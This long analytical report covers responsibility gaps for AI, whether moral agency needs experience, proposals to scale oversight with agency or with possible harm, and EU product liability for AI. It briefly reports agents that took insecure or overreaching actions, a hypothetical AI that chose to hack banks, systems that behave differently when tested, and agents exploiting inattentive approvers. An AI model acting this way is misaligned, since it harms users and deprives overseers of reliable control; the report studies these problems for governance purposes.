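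As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. Danaher thinks they often won't find any. Robots lack the necessary moral capacities, and retribution is appropriate only for people who intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, not for an engineer who made an ordinary mistake. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap. An insurance fund can't fill it, because compensating a victim doesn't give a wrongdoer what he deserves.

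Retribution is only one of the things people want when they hold someone responsible, and most of the others don't require the wrongdoer to feel anything.

| What people want | What the system would need | Does this require experience? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Accurate information about why it acted | No |
| No repetition | Behaviour that people can correct, restrict or stop | No |
| Deterrence | The ability to predict a penalty, and a goal that the penalty would frustrate | No |
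| Compensation | Money, or someone who pays on its behalf | No |
| Recognition that it did wrong | Moral understanding | Disputed |
| Remorse | Felt emotion | Yes |
| Retribution | The capacity to suffer | Yes |

Penalties could deter a system that feels nothing. People fear penalties partly because they hurt, but a trading agent that pursued profit would have a reason to avoid fines even if it felt nothing when it paid them.

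### Moral agency without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral understanding doesn't require experience either. She asks whether engineers who could give a robot any capacity except experience could make it a moral agent, which roughly means something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She considers four capacities that moral agents need.

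The first is intentional action, and Semler argues that the beliefs and desires behind it needn't be felt. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this probably doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker for a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. A critic could object that both people have other experiences, so the examples don't show that a being with none could believe or want anything. Semler adds that none of the most popular theories of belief seems to require experience.

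Moral agents also need moral concepts, which is why toddlers can act but aren't moral agents. A robot that had never felt pain could still know what causes pain, how it affects behaviour, that people want to avoid it and that inflicting it is bad. People rely on the same kind of knowledge when they think about someone else's pain. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who can identify colours only with a device and misses some of what "red" means. Semler replies that it would be too strict to say the blind person lacks the concept of red altogether.

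Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his decision because of it. A robot could do all of this by reasoning from information about the situation. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice such things quickly, but fear and self-interest also mislead them.

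Moral understanding, the last of the four, requires more than following rules. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. These abilities involve reasoning rather than feeling. As for empathy, Semler argues that it is enough to represent what another person feels without feeling it oneself.

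Semler then imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. The zombie harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason why its inability to feel what the victim feels should excuse it.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz disagrees. She accepts that competent moral agents needn't have felt every kind of pain, but thinks they need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler doubts that a little experience of pleasure and pain makes so much difference. People who have felt only ordinary sadness don't know what depression is like, and people understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong without knowing what its suffering is like. But Véliz could reply that people know from their own pain that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and apply this to the octopus. A being that had never felt anything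 would have to rely on others to tell it that pain is bad. Semler acknowledges that her own claim is partly speculative, because nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness.

Another reply accepts that the zombie understands what it did. The philosopher P. F. Strawson tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If blaming someone means demanding remorse, there is no point in blaming a being that can't feel any. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the importance of these attitudes remains one of the main open questions in the debate about responsibility gaps. Semler concedes that her argument won't persuade people who consider emotions central to responsibility. The best answer is probably that people also blame remorseless criminals, because of what they knew and chose. But those criminals, unlike the zombie, belong to a species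 whose members can normally feel remorse.

Semler's argument is only about what is possible. Her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence. On her view, these shortcomings, rather than a lack of feeling, are why existing systems aren't responsible for harm.

### Companies as a precedent

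Companies seem to show that something can be responsible without feeling anything. People blame an oil company for a spill, and courts fine it, although the company itself probably feels nothing. *Group Agency* (Christian List and Philip Pettit, 2011) gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies to AI. The agent must face a choice between good and bad or right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. A carmaker deciding whether to recall a faulty car can meet all three.

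List and Pettit also argue that blaming a company isn't just a way of blaming its members. Suppose three directors agree to launch a car if its brakes, battery and steering each win a majority vote. Each director distrusts a different part, so each part passes by two votes to one. The company then launches a car that none of its directors considers safe.

A critic could reply that the directors still did all the judging. They know what it is like to be hurt, and any of them could have objected to the procedure. Punishing the company also affects people, since a fine costs the shareholders money and a conviction may embarrass the managers. Semler notes that a company's members are conscious, but she doesn't base her argument on this.

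If a company's staff and shareholders were replaced one by one with AI systems that did the same things, eventually nobody who feels anything would be left. Assuming the company could still have legal standing, a court could take its money or order it to change its procedures, and the threat of a fine could still deter it. But nobody would feel ashamed of what it had done or suffer from the fine. If Semler is right that understanding doesn't require experience, the company could still meet List and Pettit's conditions. If Véliz is right, it couldn't, because the people who understood the harm would be gone. Real companies are therefore much better evidence that a system without experience can be held accountable than that it can be blamed.

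List is more optimistic. In later work comparing group agents with AI, he argues that an AI system could in principle be a responsible agent, as a company can. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

### Do AI systems pass a functional test?

Dai argues that AI systems fail List and Pettit's test, even though the test doesn't mention experience. A language model might face significant choices about what to write and be able to judge them. But writing that one action is better than another isn't the same as taking it, so the model lacks control over most of what it judges. It controls its own text, but this makes it responsible at most for individual passages, not for broader patterns of harm.

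This objection is weaker for language-model agents than for the chatbots Dai mainly discusses. An agent with access to a shop's payment system can issue a refund as well as write that a refund would be fair. It is less clear whether such an agent's judgements guide its choices. In the tests by Shayegani and colleagues, o4-mini recommended a safe setting and then used an insecure one. People also act against their better judgement, and others still blame them, but an agent whose judgements rarely affected its actions would lack the control that List and Pettit require.

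Dai also argues that holding a system responsible requires a penalty that could shape its future behaviour, and that no such penalty may exist. Developers can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, but a mechanic can also change a car's behaviour by repairing its brakes, and that doesn't hold the car responsible. A penalty would have to work through the system's own goals, as a fine does with a company. Dai proposes treating AI as the outcome of political processes and asking who took part in the decisions that shaped it and whether those decisions were legitimate.

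### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders avoid much of this dispute by separating accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if the agent is its source. To be responsible, the agent must also have had the right kind of intentions. Oedipus killed his father without knowing the man was his father, so he is accountable for the killing but not responsible for it. An AI agent that emptied the wrong customer's bank account could be accountable in the same way, and engineers could respond by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it.

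This is weaker than accountability in the usual sense, because the agent needn't explain itself or face consequences that matter to it. Semler considers such definitions of moral agency highly revisionary, but they let investigators identify what an AI system did wrong and fix it without first deciding whether anyone is to blame. The distinction doesn't entitle a company to blame its software, as Air Canada tried to do, because deleting a program doesn't excuse the people who deployed it.

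### Is there a gap?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of views, from fatalists, who think nobody can close the responsibility gap, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap and emphasises forward-looking responsibility for putting things right. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons aren't morally problematic in principle.

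People make many decisions before an AI system causes harm, which is one reason to doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Suppose a coding agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. Nobody foresaw that particular deletion, but the developer knew that such agents sometimes delete files, the hospital gave this one access to its only copy, and an employee left it running overnight. Each of them may be to blame for taking a risk, in which case the problem is that several people are responsible rather than none.

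This answer works less well when everyone was careful. If the developer tested the agent thoroughly, the hospital kept backups and the agent still found an unexpected way to cause harm, a deflationist can call it an accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars. Sparrow would object that a victim of the autonomous aircraft in his example didn't die by accident, because the aircraft chose to attack. The harm may also be out of proportion to anyone's fault. If a dozen people each make a small mistake and together cause a catastrophe, all of them deserve some blame, but perhaps none of them deserves the severe punishment that the victims want.

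Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. This reduces the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because that person has agreed to take the blame. But agreeing doesn't make someone guilty, so the proposal fills the retribution gap only if people are willing to punish someone who did nothing wrong.

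Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that people should sometimes welcome a gap. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, letting a machine choose could spare a doctor the burden of a decision that is bad either way. But organisations might use the same reasoning to escape blame for choices that were merely inconvenient. In The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* (2023), Matthias said closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

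### How people assign blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied whom people blame. They ran five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States, using versions of a story about a bank hack. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

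In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses and the user 42. For blame, the averages were 78 and 45.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. The table gives the average blame ratings. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants.

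| Version of the story | Blame for human | Blame for AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Human asks AI for money, and AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks human for money, and human decides to hack | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

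Blame shifted from the human to the AI when the AI chose the means, but letting it choose the goal too made almost no further difference. Participants judged humans more harshly for the same decision, giving 94 to a human who decided to hack the bank and 74 to an AI that did. Earlier results were mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed automated vehicles more than humans, and a study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision.

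The fourth experiment, with 160 people, added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the losses in both versions. Adding the developer reduced ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed ratings of the AI. In the fifth experiment, also with 160 people, the AI in the story consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system.

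Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts autonomously. But Matthias argued that blaming humans in such cases would be unjust, not that people wouldn't do it, and if Danaher is right, people will look for someone to blame. The developer in the story had also behaved badly, so the experiments don't show how people would judge a careful developer.

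Carro and Lagnado describe their aim as explanatory rather than normative, and there are good reasons not to treat the ratings as a guide to who deserves blame. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, but this doesn't show that the pigs were guilty. In the fifth experiment, the user received only about half as much blame when the story described two components instead of one AI system. The user made the same request in both versions, so it is hard to see how the user could deserve so much less blame in the two-component version.

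## Whether oversight should rise with agency

A company has to decide how closely to supervise an AI system before it knows whether the system will cause harm. One view is that oversight should rise with agency, because the more a system plans, persists and starts tasks by itself, the harder it is to predict from its instructions what it will do. Critics think oversight should depend mainly on how much damage a system could do, regardless of how much agency it has.

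### The Functional Intentionality Test

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) contains the most explicit proposal for matching oversight to agency. Its authors worry about harm from a long chain of a system's actions, none of which a person chose. The system's supervisors may remain legally responsible for it but lose the practical ability to understand it or step in. Chiappetta and Mahari therefore want supervision to increase as a system behaves more like something with intentions. They use "intentions" to mean a pattern of behaviour, so an evaluator can apply their test without deciding whether the system feels anything.

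Their Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) grades five features of behaviour from 0 to 4:

- **Purpose:** the system organises its behaviour around a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the later consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts actions that go beyond following a prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together as means to its end.

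Evaluators would grade the system by giving it planning problems and tasks that require several tools, and by disturbing it partway through to see whether it carries on. The FIT score is the plain average of the five grades and determines the system's level. Chiappetta and Mahari describe safeguards for lower, moderate and higher levels, which correspond roughly to the rows below.

| Level | FIT score | Safeguards |
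|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Below 1.0, and from 1.0 to just under 2.0 | Standard monitoring |
| 2 | From 2.0 to just under 3.0 | Human approval at set checkpoints, restricted tools, structured logs |
| 3 and 4 | From 3.0 to just under 3.6, and 3.6 or more | Mandatory human approval for high-impact actions, isolation from outside systems, continuous evaluation, a plan for incidents |

Developers can also lower a system's level by changing its design. Giving it less memory reduces its temporal commitment, for example, and banning self-initiated actions reduces its volition. Chiappetta and Mahari think developers shouldn't let systems reach the highest levels by default, and give levels 1 and 2 as examples of suitable limits.

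Nobody has validated the test. Chiappetta and Mahari call it a measurement proposal and describe the cut-offs as provisional. They leave it to later research to find out whether different evaluators would give the same grades and whether the scores relate to what happens after deployment.

### What the average hides

Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate the test with a hypothetical system that drafts commercial contracts for a lawyer. It proposes clauses, anticipates legal and financial risks, revises on its own initiative and pursues the same goal across drafts. They estimate its score at about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. Because the system might change a clause to the client's disadvantage without anyone noticing, they suggest that the lawyer should have to approve key clauses, and that the developer should restrict which changes the system can make alone and how much it carries over between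 drafts.

They don't give separate grades for this system, but a 3 for every feature would produce the score. The table compares that set of grades with three others.

| System | Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Temporal commitment | Coherence | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract drafter | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Contract drafter, stricter evaluator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
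| Planner that initiates nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Self-starter with no foresight | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |

The first two rows differ by one point on one feature, but that difference puts the contract drafter a level lower and removes some of its safeguards. Nobody knows how consistently evaluators grade, so a single judgement is a weak basis for removing them.

The last two rows are more troubling. The planner draws up excellent long-term plans on request and then waits. The self-starter launches projects that nobody asked for and persists with them without considering their consequences. Both have the same score and level, but a rule requiring approval for self-initiated actions would not affect the planner and might be the most important safeguard for the self-starter.

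Chiappetta and Mahari partly anticipate this. For a system with high volition and temporal commitment but little foresight, they suggest limiting long tasks and self-initiated use of tools. This sensible advice relies on the separate grades and makes no use of their average. Adding up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality had the same problem.

A further difficulty is that more foresight leads to more oversight under the test. Suppose the developer limits how far ahead the contract drafter plans, and its foresight falls from 3 to 0. Its score falls to 2.4, so under the test it needs less supervision, although a drafter that can't anticipate legal risks will probably write worse contracts. The agents that Shayegani and colleagues tested went wrong largely because they disregarded consequences. But foresight would also help a system deceive its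 supervisors, and Chiappetta and Mahari recommend extra safeguards against strategic manipulation where foresight and coherence are strong. Whether foresight makes a system safer depends on what the system is trying to achieve, which the test doesn't grade.

### Oversight according to possible harm

A content recommender that ranks posts by how likely users are to click on them might get 3 for purpose, 2 for coherence and 1 for everything else. Its FIT score would be 1.6, so it would need only standard monitoring, even if it chose what millions of people read and made many of them angrier or more anxious. An agent playing a long strategy game in a sealed simulation could get 4 for every feature and still be unable to hurt anyone.

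Examples like these are the main reason to base oversight on possible harm. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) comes close to this view in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad it would be. Autonomy affects the likelihood because a system that chooses its own steps is less predictable. The severity depends on things like the system's access to sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

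Suppose a scheduling agent works out its own steps and makes a mistake in one task out of 100, and each mistake costs $10. A payment agent follows a fixed procedure and makes a mistake in one task out of 10,000, but each mistake costs $100,000. The expected loss is 10 cents per task for the scheduling agent and $10 per task for the payment agent. The payment agent's expected loss is a hundred times greater, even though it has less autonomy and makes mistakes less often.

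IMDA also describes how Dayos, an automation company, supervises an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A single agency score for the agent couldn't produce this arrangement, because the agent has a different level of freedom for each group of requests.

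Assessments of harm can be wrong too. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but an impostor who tricked the agent into resetting an employee's password could steal the files in that employee's account, and nobody could reverse the theft.

Agency still matters, because a list of what a system can reach may be incomplete. Some of the agents that Shayegani and colleagues tested used powerful system commands when the ordinary menus failed, where a less persistent system with the same permissions would have stopped. This suggests setting a minimum level of oversight based on possible harm and access, and raising it for systems that are good at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Lowering the minimum for systems with little agency would be harder to justify, since the payment agent can lose $100,000 by following its procedure.

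### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, agree that risk rises with autonomy but don't think closer supervision is always an adequate response. They want developers to stop short of full autonomy. Their levels of autonomy depend on how much of a program's operation the AI model controls.

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
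|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it has the request |

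Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, news reports and descriptions of commercial products, and compared benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They found that more autonomy can make agents more efficient and helpful, but also increases the risks to safety, privacy and security. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around such limits. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify this risk.

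Some researchers disagree, arguing that fully autonomous systems could help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, and that very general AI could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such general systems, humans should still keep some control over them. This is a reasonable answer if humans can keep control without giving up much. It is weaker where people can't follow the work well enough to improve it, since their corrections may introduce mistakes.

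The proposal is also unclear about which systems it would prohibit. In their table of levels, Mitchell and colleagues classify an agent as fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely. In the text, they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that can test its work only on an isolated copy of a program would be fully autonomous by the first definition but not the second. The second is much easier to defend, because it lets developers build useful coding agents as long as they can enforce the constraints.

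Mitchell and colleagues rely on arguments and reports rather than accident rates at each level of autonomy. Their most striking example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were incoming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong argument for human checks, but the computers only reported an attack and had hardly any agency. The check was vital because a mistake could have started a nuclear war, so the example supports basing oversight on possible harm at least as strongly as it supports limiting autonomy.

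### Choosing the human's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start instead with the user. They argue that developers can choose how much a user is involved, whatever the system is capable of. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale on which higher levels of autonomy become available as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, but point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

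They imagine giving the same agent, with the same tools, a request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. The user could have any of five roles:

1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports when asked.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent divide up the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
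3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for advice, such as which literature to explore further.
4. **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants confirmation of a consequential step.
5. **Observer:** the agent produces the whole report, and the user can only read its log or switch it off.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. If oversight rose with autonomy alone, the calculator agent would need more oversight than the second agent, which seems wrong unless something important depends on the calculations.

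Their definition also makes the rule that more autonomy requires more oversight circular. If autonomy means acting without a user's involvement, every approval step reduces it. An assessor therefore can't decide how many approvals a system needs by looking at how autonomous it is once the approvals are in place. The assessor could instead consider what the system would do without approvals, or require other safeguards, such as narrower access, for systems that ask for few approvals. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) takes the second approach. It uses Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires more rigorous governance at the higher ones.

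Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the agent would need a new certificate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeded often enough, it would be at level 5. If not, the evaluator would add approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeded often enough.

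This procedure could misclassify a reckless agent. Suppose an agent never asks for help and gets most of its tasks wrong. It fails the first round, so it gets a level below 5, although in practice it acts without involving anyone. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs to do well. To decide on oversight, an evaluator would also have to check whether the agent stops and asks when it needs that help.

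### What rules and guidance say now

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system (paragraph 3). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely (paragraph 4). Autonomy is one of three factors, and it matters only if the system is "high-risk", a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 doesn't apply to an agent used for something outside that category, even if the agent is highly autonomous.

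One provision bases its oversight requirement entirely on the stakes. Before anyone acts on a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must verify it separately. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. An identification system of this kind may only compare images, but a false match could lead to action against the wrong person.

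According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III systems.

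IMDA's framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. It also acknowledges that nobody can continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. In one of its examples, Tencent's coding agent can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them or contact other systems. The agent is equally capable in each case, but whether it needs permission depends on what the action could affect.

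American agencies have concentrated on technical standards. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from NIST, the national standards institute, supports voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and security research, without setting levels of oversight. NIST has also continued to work on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorization, including in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill, introduced by Senator Mark Warner, that would require consumer agents to keep records and to act only within an authorization that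 the user can revoke. The bill would limit what an agent may do for its user regardless of its score on any test of agency.

### Gaming the score

If a higher agency score leads to more expensive oversight, developers have a reason to seek a lower one. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that a system might behave differently in the test than after deployment. A developer could also switch off the system's memory for the test, or redesign the system just enough to lower its score from 3.0 to 2.8.

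Small changes can greatly affect the results of such tests. For example, Shayegani and colleagues made agents much less reckless by telling them to pause and reflect before each step. A developer could include that instruction during an evaluation and leave it out of the product, and the result would then be accurate only for the system that the evaluators tested.

One reply is to test the deployed version, with its real memory, tools and instructions, and to repeat the test whenever these change. This would prevent the cruder tricks, but it would not catch a system that behaves differently because it recognises a test. Another reply is to rely more on access, which is easier to verify. An auditor does not need to run an agent to check whether it has permission to make payments. Companies can game this too, for example by dividing permissions among several agents that work together, so the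 auditor has to consider what the whole group can access.

### When approval becomes routine

A more serious objection is that human approval may stop working as people get used to it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable, so making an agent more reliable can make its supervisor less careful. Supervisors also have less time for each request as the number of requests grows. Someone who reviews 20 requests an hour has three minutes for each, but someone who reviews 600 has six seconds. If a more agentic system generates more requests, requiring a person to approve each one could reduce actual oversight even though the rule appears to increase it.

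Feng and colleagues likewise regard "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents whose users act as approvers. They add that if a user will approve anything, an agent that needs approval may be about as dangerous as one that doesn't. An agent whose aims differed from its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Very few rejections and very fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping or of a good agent. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its requests, even a perfect reviewer will find nothing to reject in more than a third of batches of 100 requests. The figures become more informative if the organisation sometimes inserts requests it knows are wrong and counts how many the reviewer catches.

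Article 14 of the EU's rules requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hospital has appointed a supervisor and given her a stop button, while an experiment could show whether she notices a dangerous recommendation in time to press the button.

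Approval is still useful, but these problems are a reason to request it rarely, for actions that a person has the time and knowledge to judge, and to set firmer limits on other actions. Dayos does this by letting engineers review moderately risky repairs and barring the agent from making security changes. More oversight of a more agentic system can therefore mean giving it fewer powers without requiring more approvals.

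### What data would decide between agency and harm

To test whether agency scores predict harm, researchers would need a large sample of deployments, each graded before it begins. A list of accidents wouldn't be enough, because it would leave out similar systems that caused none. For each deployment, researchers would record the five FIT grades, what the system can access, how much damage a mistake could do, whether people could reverse it, and how many tasks the system performs. They would then count incidents and losses over a year or more, without showing the grades to the people counting.

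The next step would be to predict incidents at companies left out of the first analysis, using access and stakes alone, the FIT score alone, and both together. Suppose that among agents that can only read files, incidents occur in 2 of every 100,000 tasks for those with low FIT scores and 3 for those with high scores. Among agents that can make payments, the figures are 20 and 60. Access would be the better predictor, but the incident rate among agents that can make payments would still be three times as high for those with high FIT scores, so agency would be worth measuring in that group. If the last figure were 21, the FIT score would add almost nothing to the prediction.

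Researchers should also test the five grades separately, because volition might predict more incidents and foresight fewer, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

Existing oversight could distort the results. If companies supervised high-scoring systems more closely and this prevented accidents, those systems might have no more incidents than the others, and the score would wrongly appear useless. Researchers would have to record how closely each company supervised its system. For low-stakes tasks, they could also randomly choose which of several similar deployments required approval. They couldn't ethically do this with payments or medical decisions. The worst accidents would probably be too rare to compare statistically, so regulators would still have to rely on estimates of the most damage a system could do.

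## Who pays for harm: products, tools and agents in law

When an AI system causes harm despite careful oversight, somebody has to bear the cost. Legislators have written few laws specifically for AI agents, so courts mostly have to fit these systems into existing categories. A court can treat a deployed system as a product, whose maker is liable for defects, as a tool that a business uses to act or communicate, or as something like a legal agent, whose acts bind a principal within the limits of its authority. None of these categories requires the system to feel anything, but they depend on different assumptions about what it does.

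### The system as a product

Under product liability, someone injured by an exploding bottle has to prove that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the bottler was careless. The European Union has had such a rule since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces that rule and makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on a system someone else built. Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

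A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or than the law requires. Applying this test doesn't require deciding whether the product has goals. An agent that pursues the wrong objective and an agent with an ordinary bug are both defective if they are unsafe. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they don't use for work. Companies can't claim for their own losses, so a hospital couldn't claim if its coding agent deleted its appointment records. Nobody can claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. The directive also excludes information, such as the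 content of an e-book, so it may not cover a chatbot that only gives dangerous advice. An agent that orders the wrong medicine fits the definition of a product more easily.

### Learning after sale

Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning robot pet to be responsible when it gallops into a child. According to the recitals of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which explain its aims, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should nevertheless remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

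Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including an update, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. "Control" has a weaker meaning here than in Matthias's argument. A manufacturer has control as long as it can still send updates, even if it can't predict what the product will do. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers therefore keeps control in this sense, however independently the agent acts.

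If continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the law treats the result as a new product from that moment. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on sale. Suppose an agent goes on sale in 2027, and in 2033 its learning leads to a new and more dangerous use that its maker hadn't foreseen. People could then bring claims until 2043.

Part of Matthias's gap remains, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. A developer might try this defence for behaviour that no one had seen before in an AI system. Countries have some freedom to restrict it. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

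### Proving a defect

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when even a system's makers can't explain its behaviour. The European Parliament and Council therefore require courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has a duty to do so.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
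- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.

Another presumption will probably matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. Suppose an AI agent that controls an infusion pump gives a patient twice the prescribed dose, and no expert can work out why from its records. Her lawyer shows that the prescription was correct and that no nurse changed the setting. This could be enough to make a defect likely, even if she can't explain how the neural network works. The manufacturer would then have to rebut the presumption.

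### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

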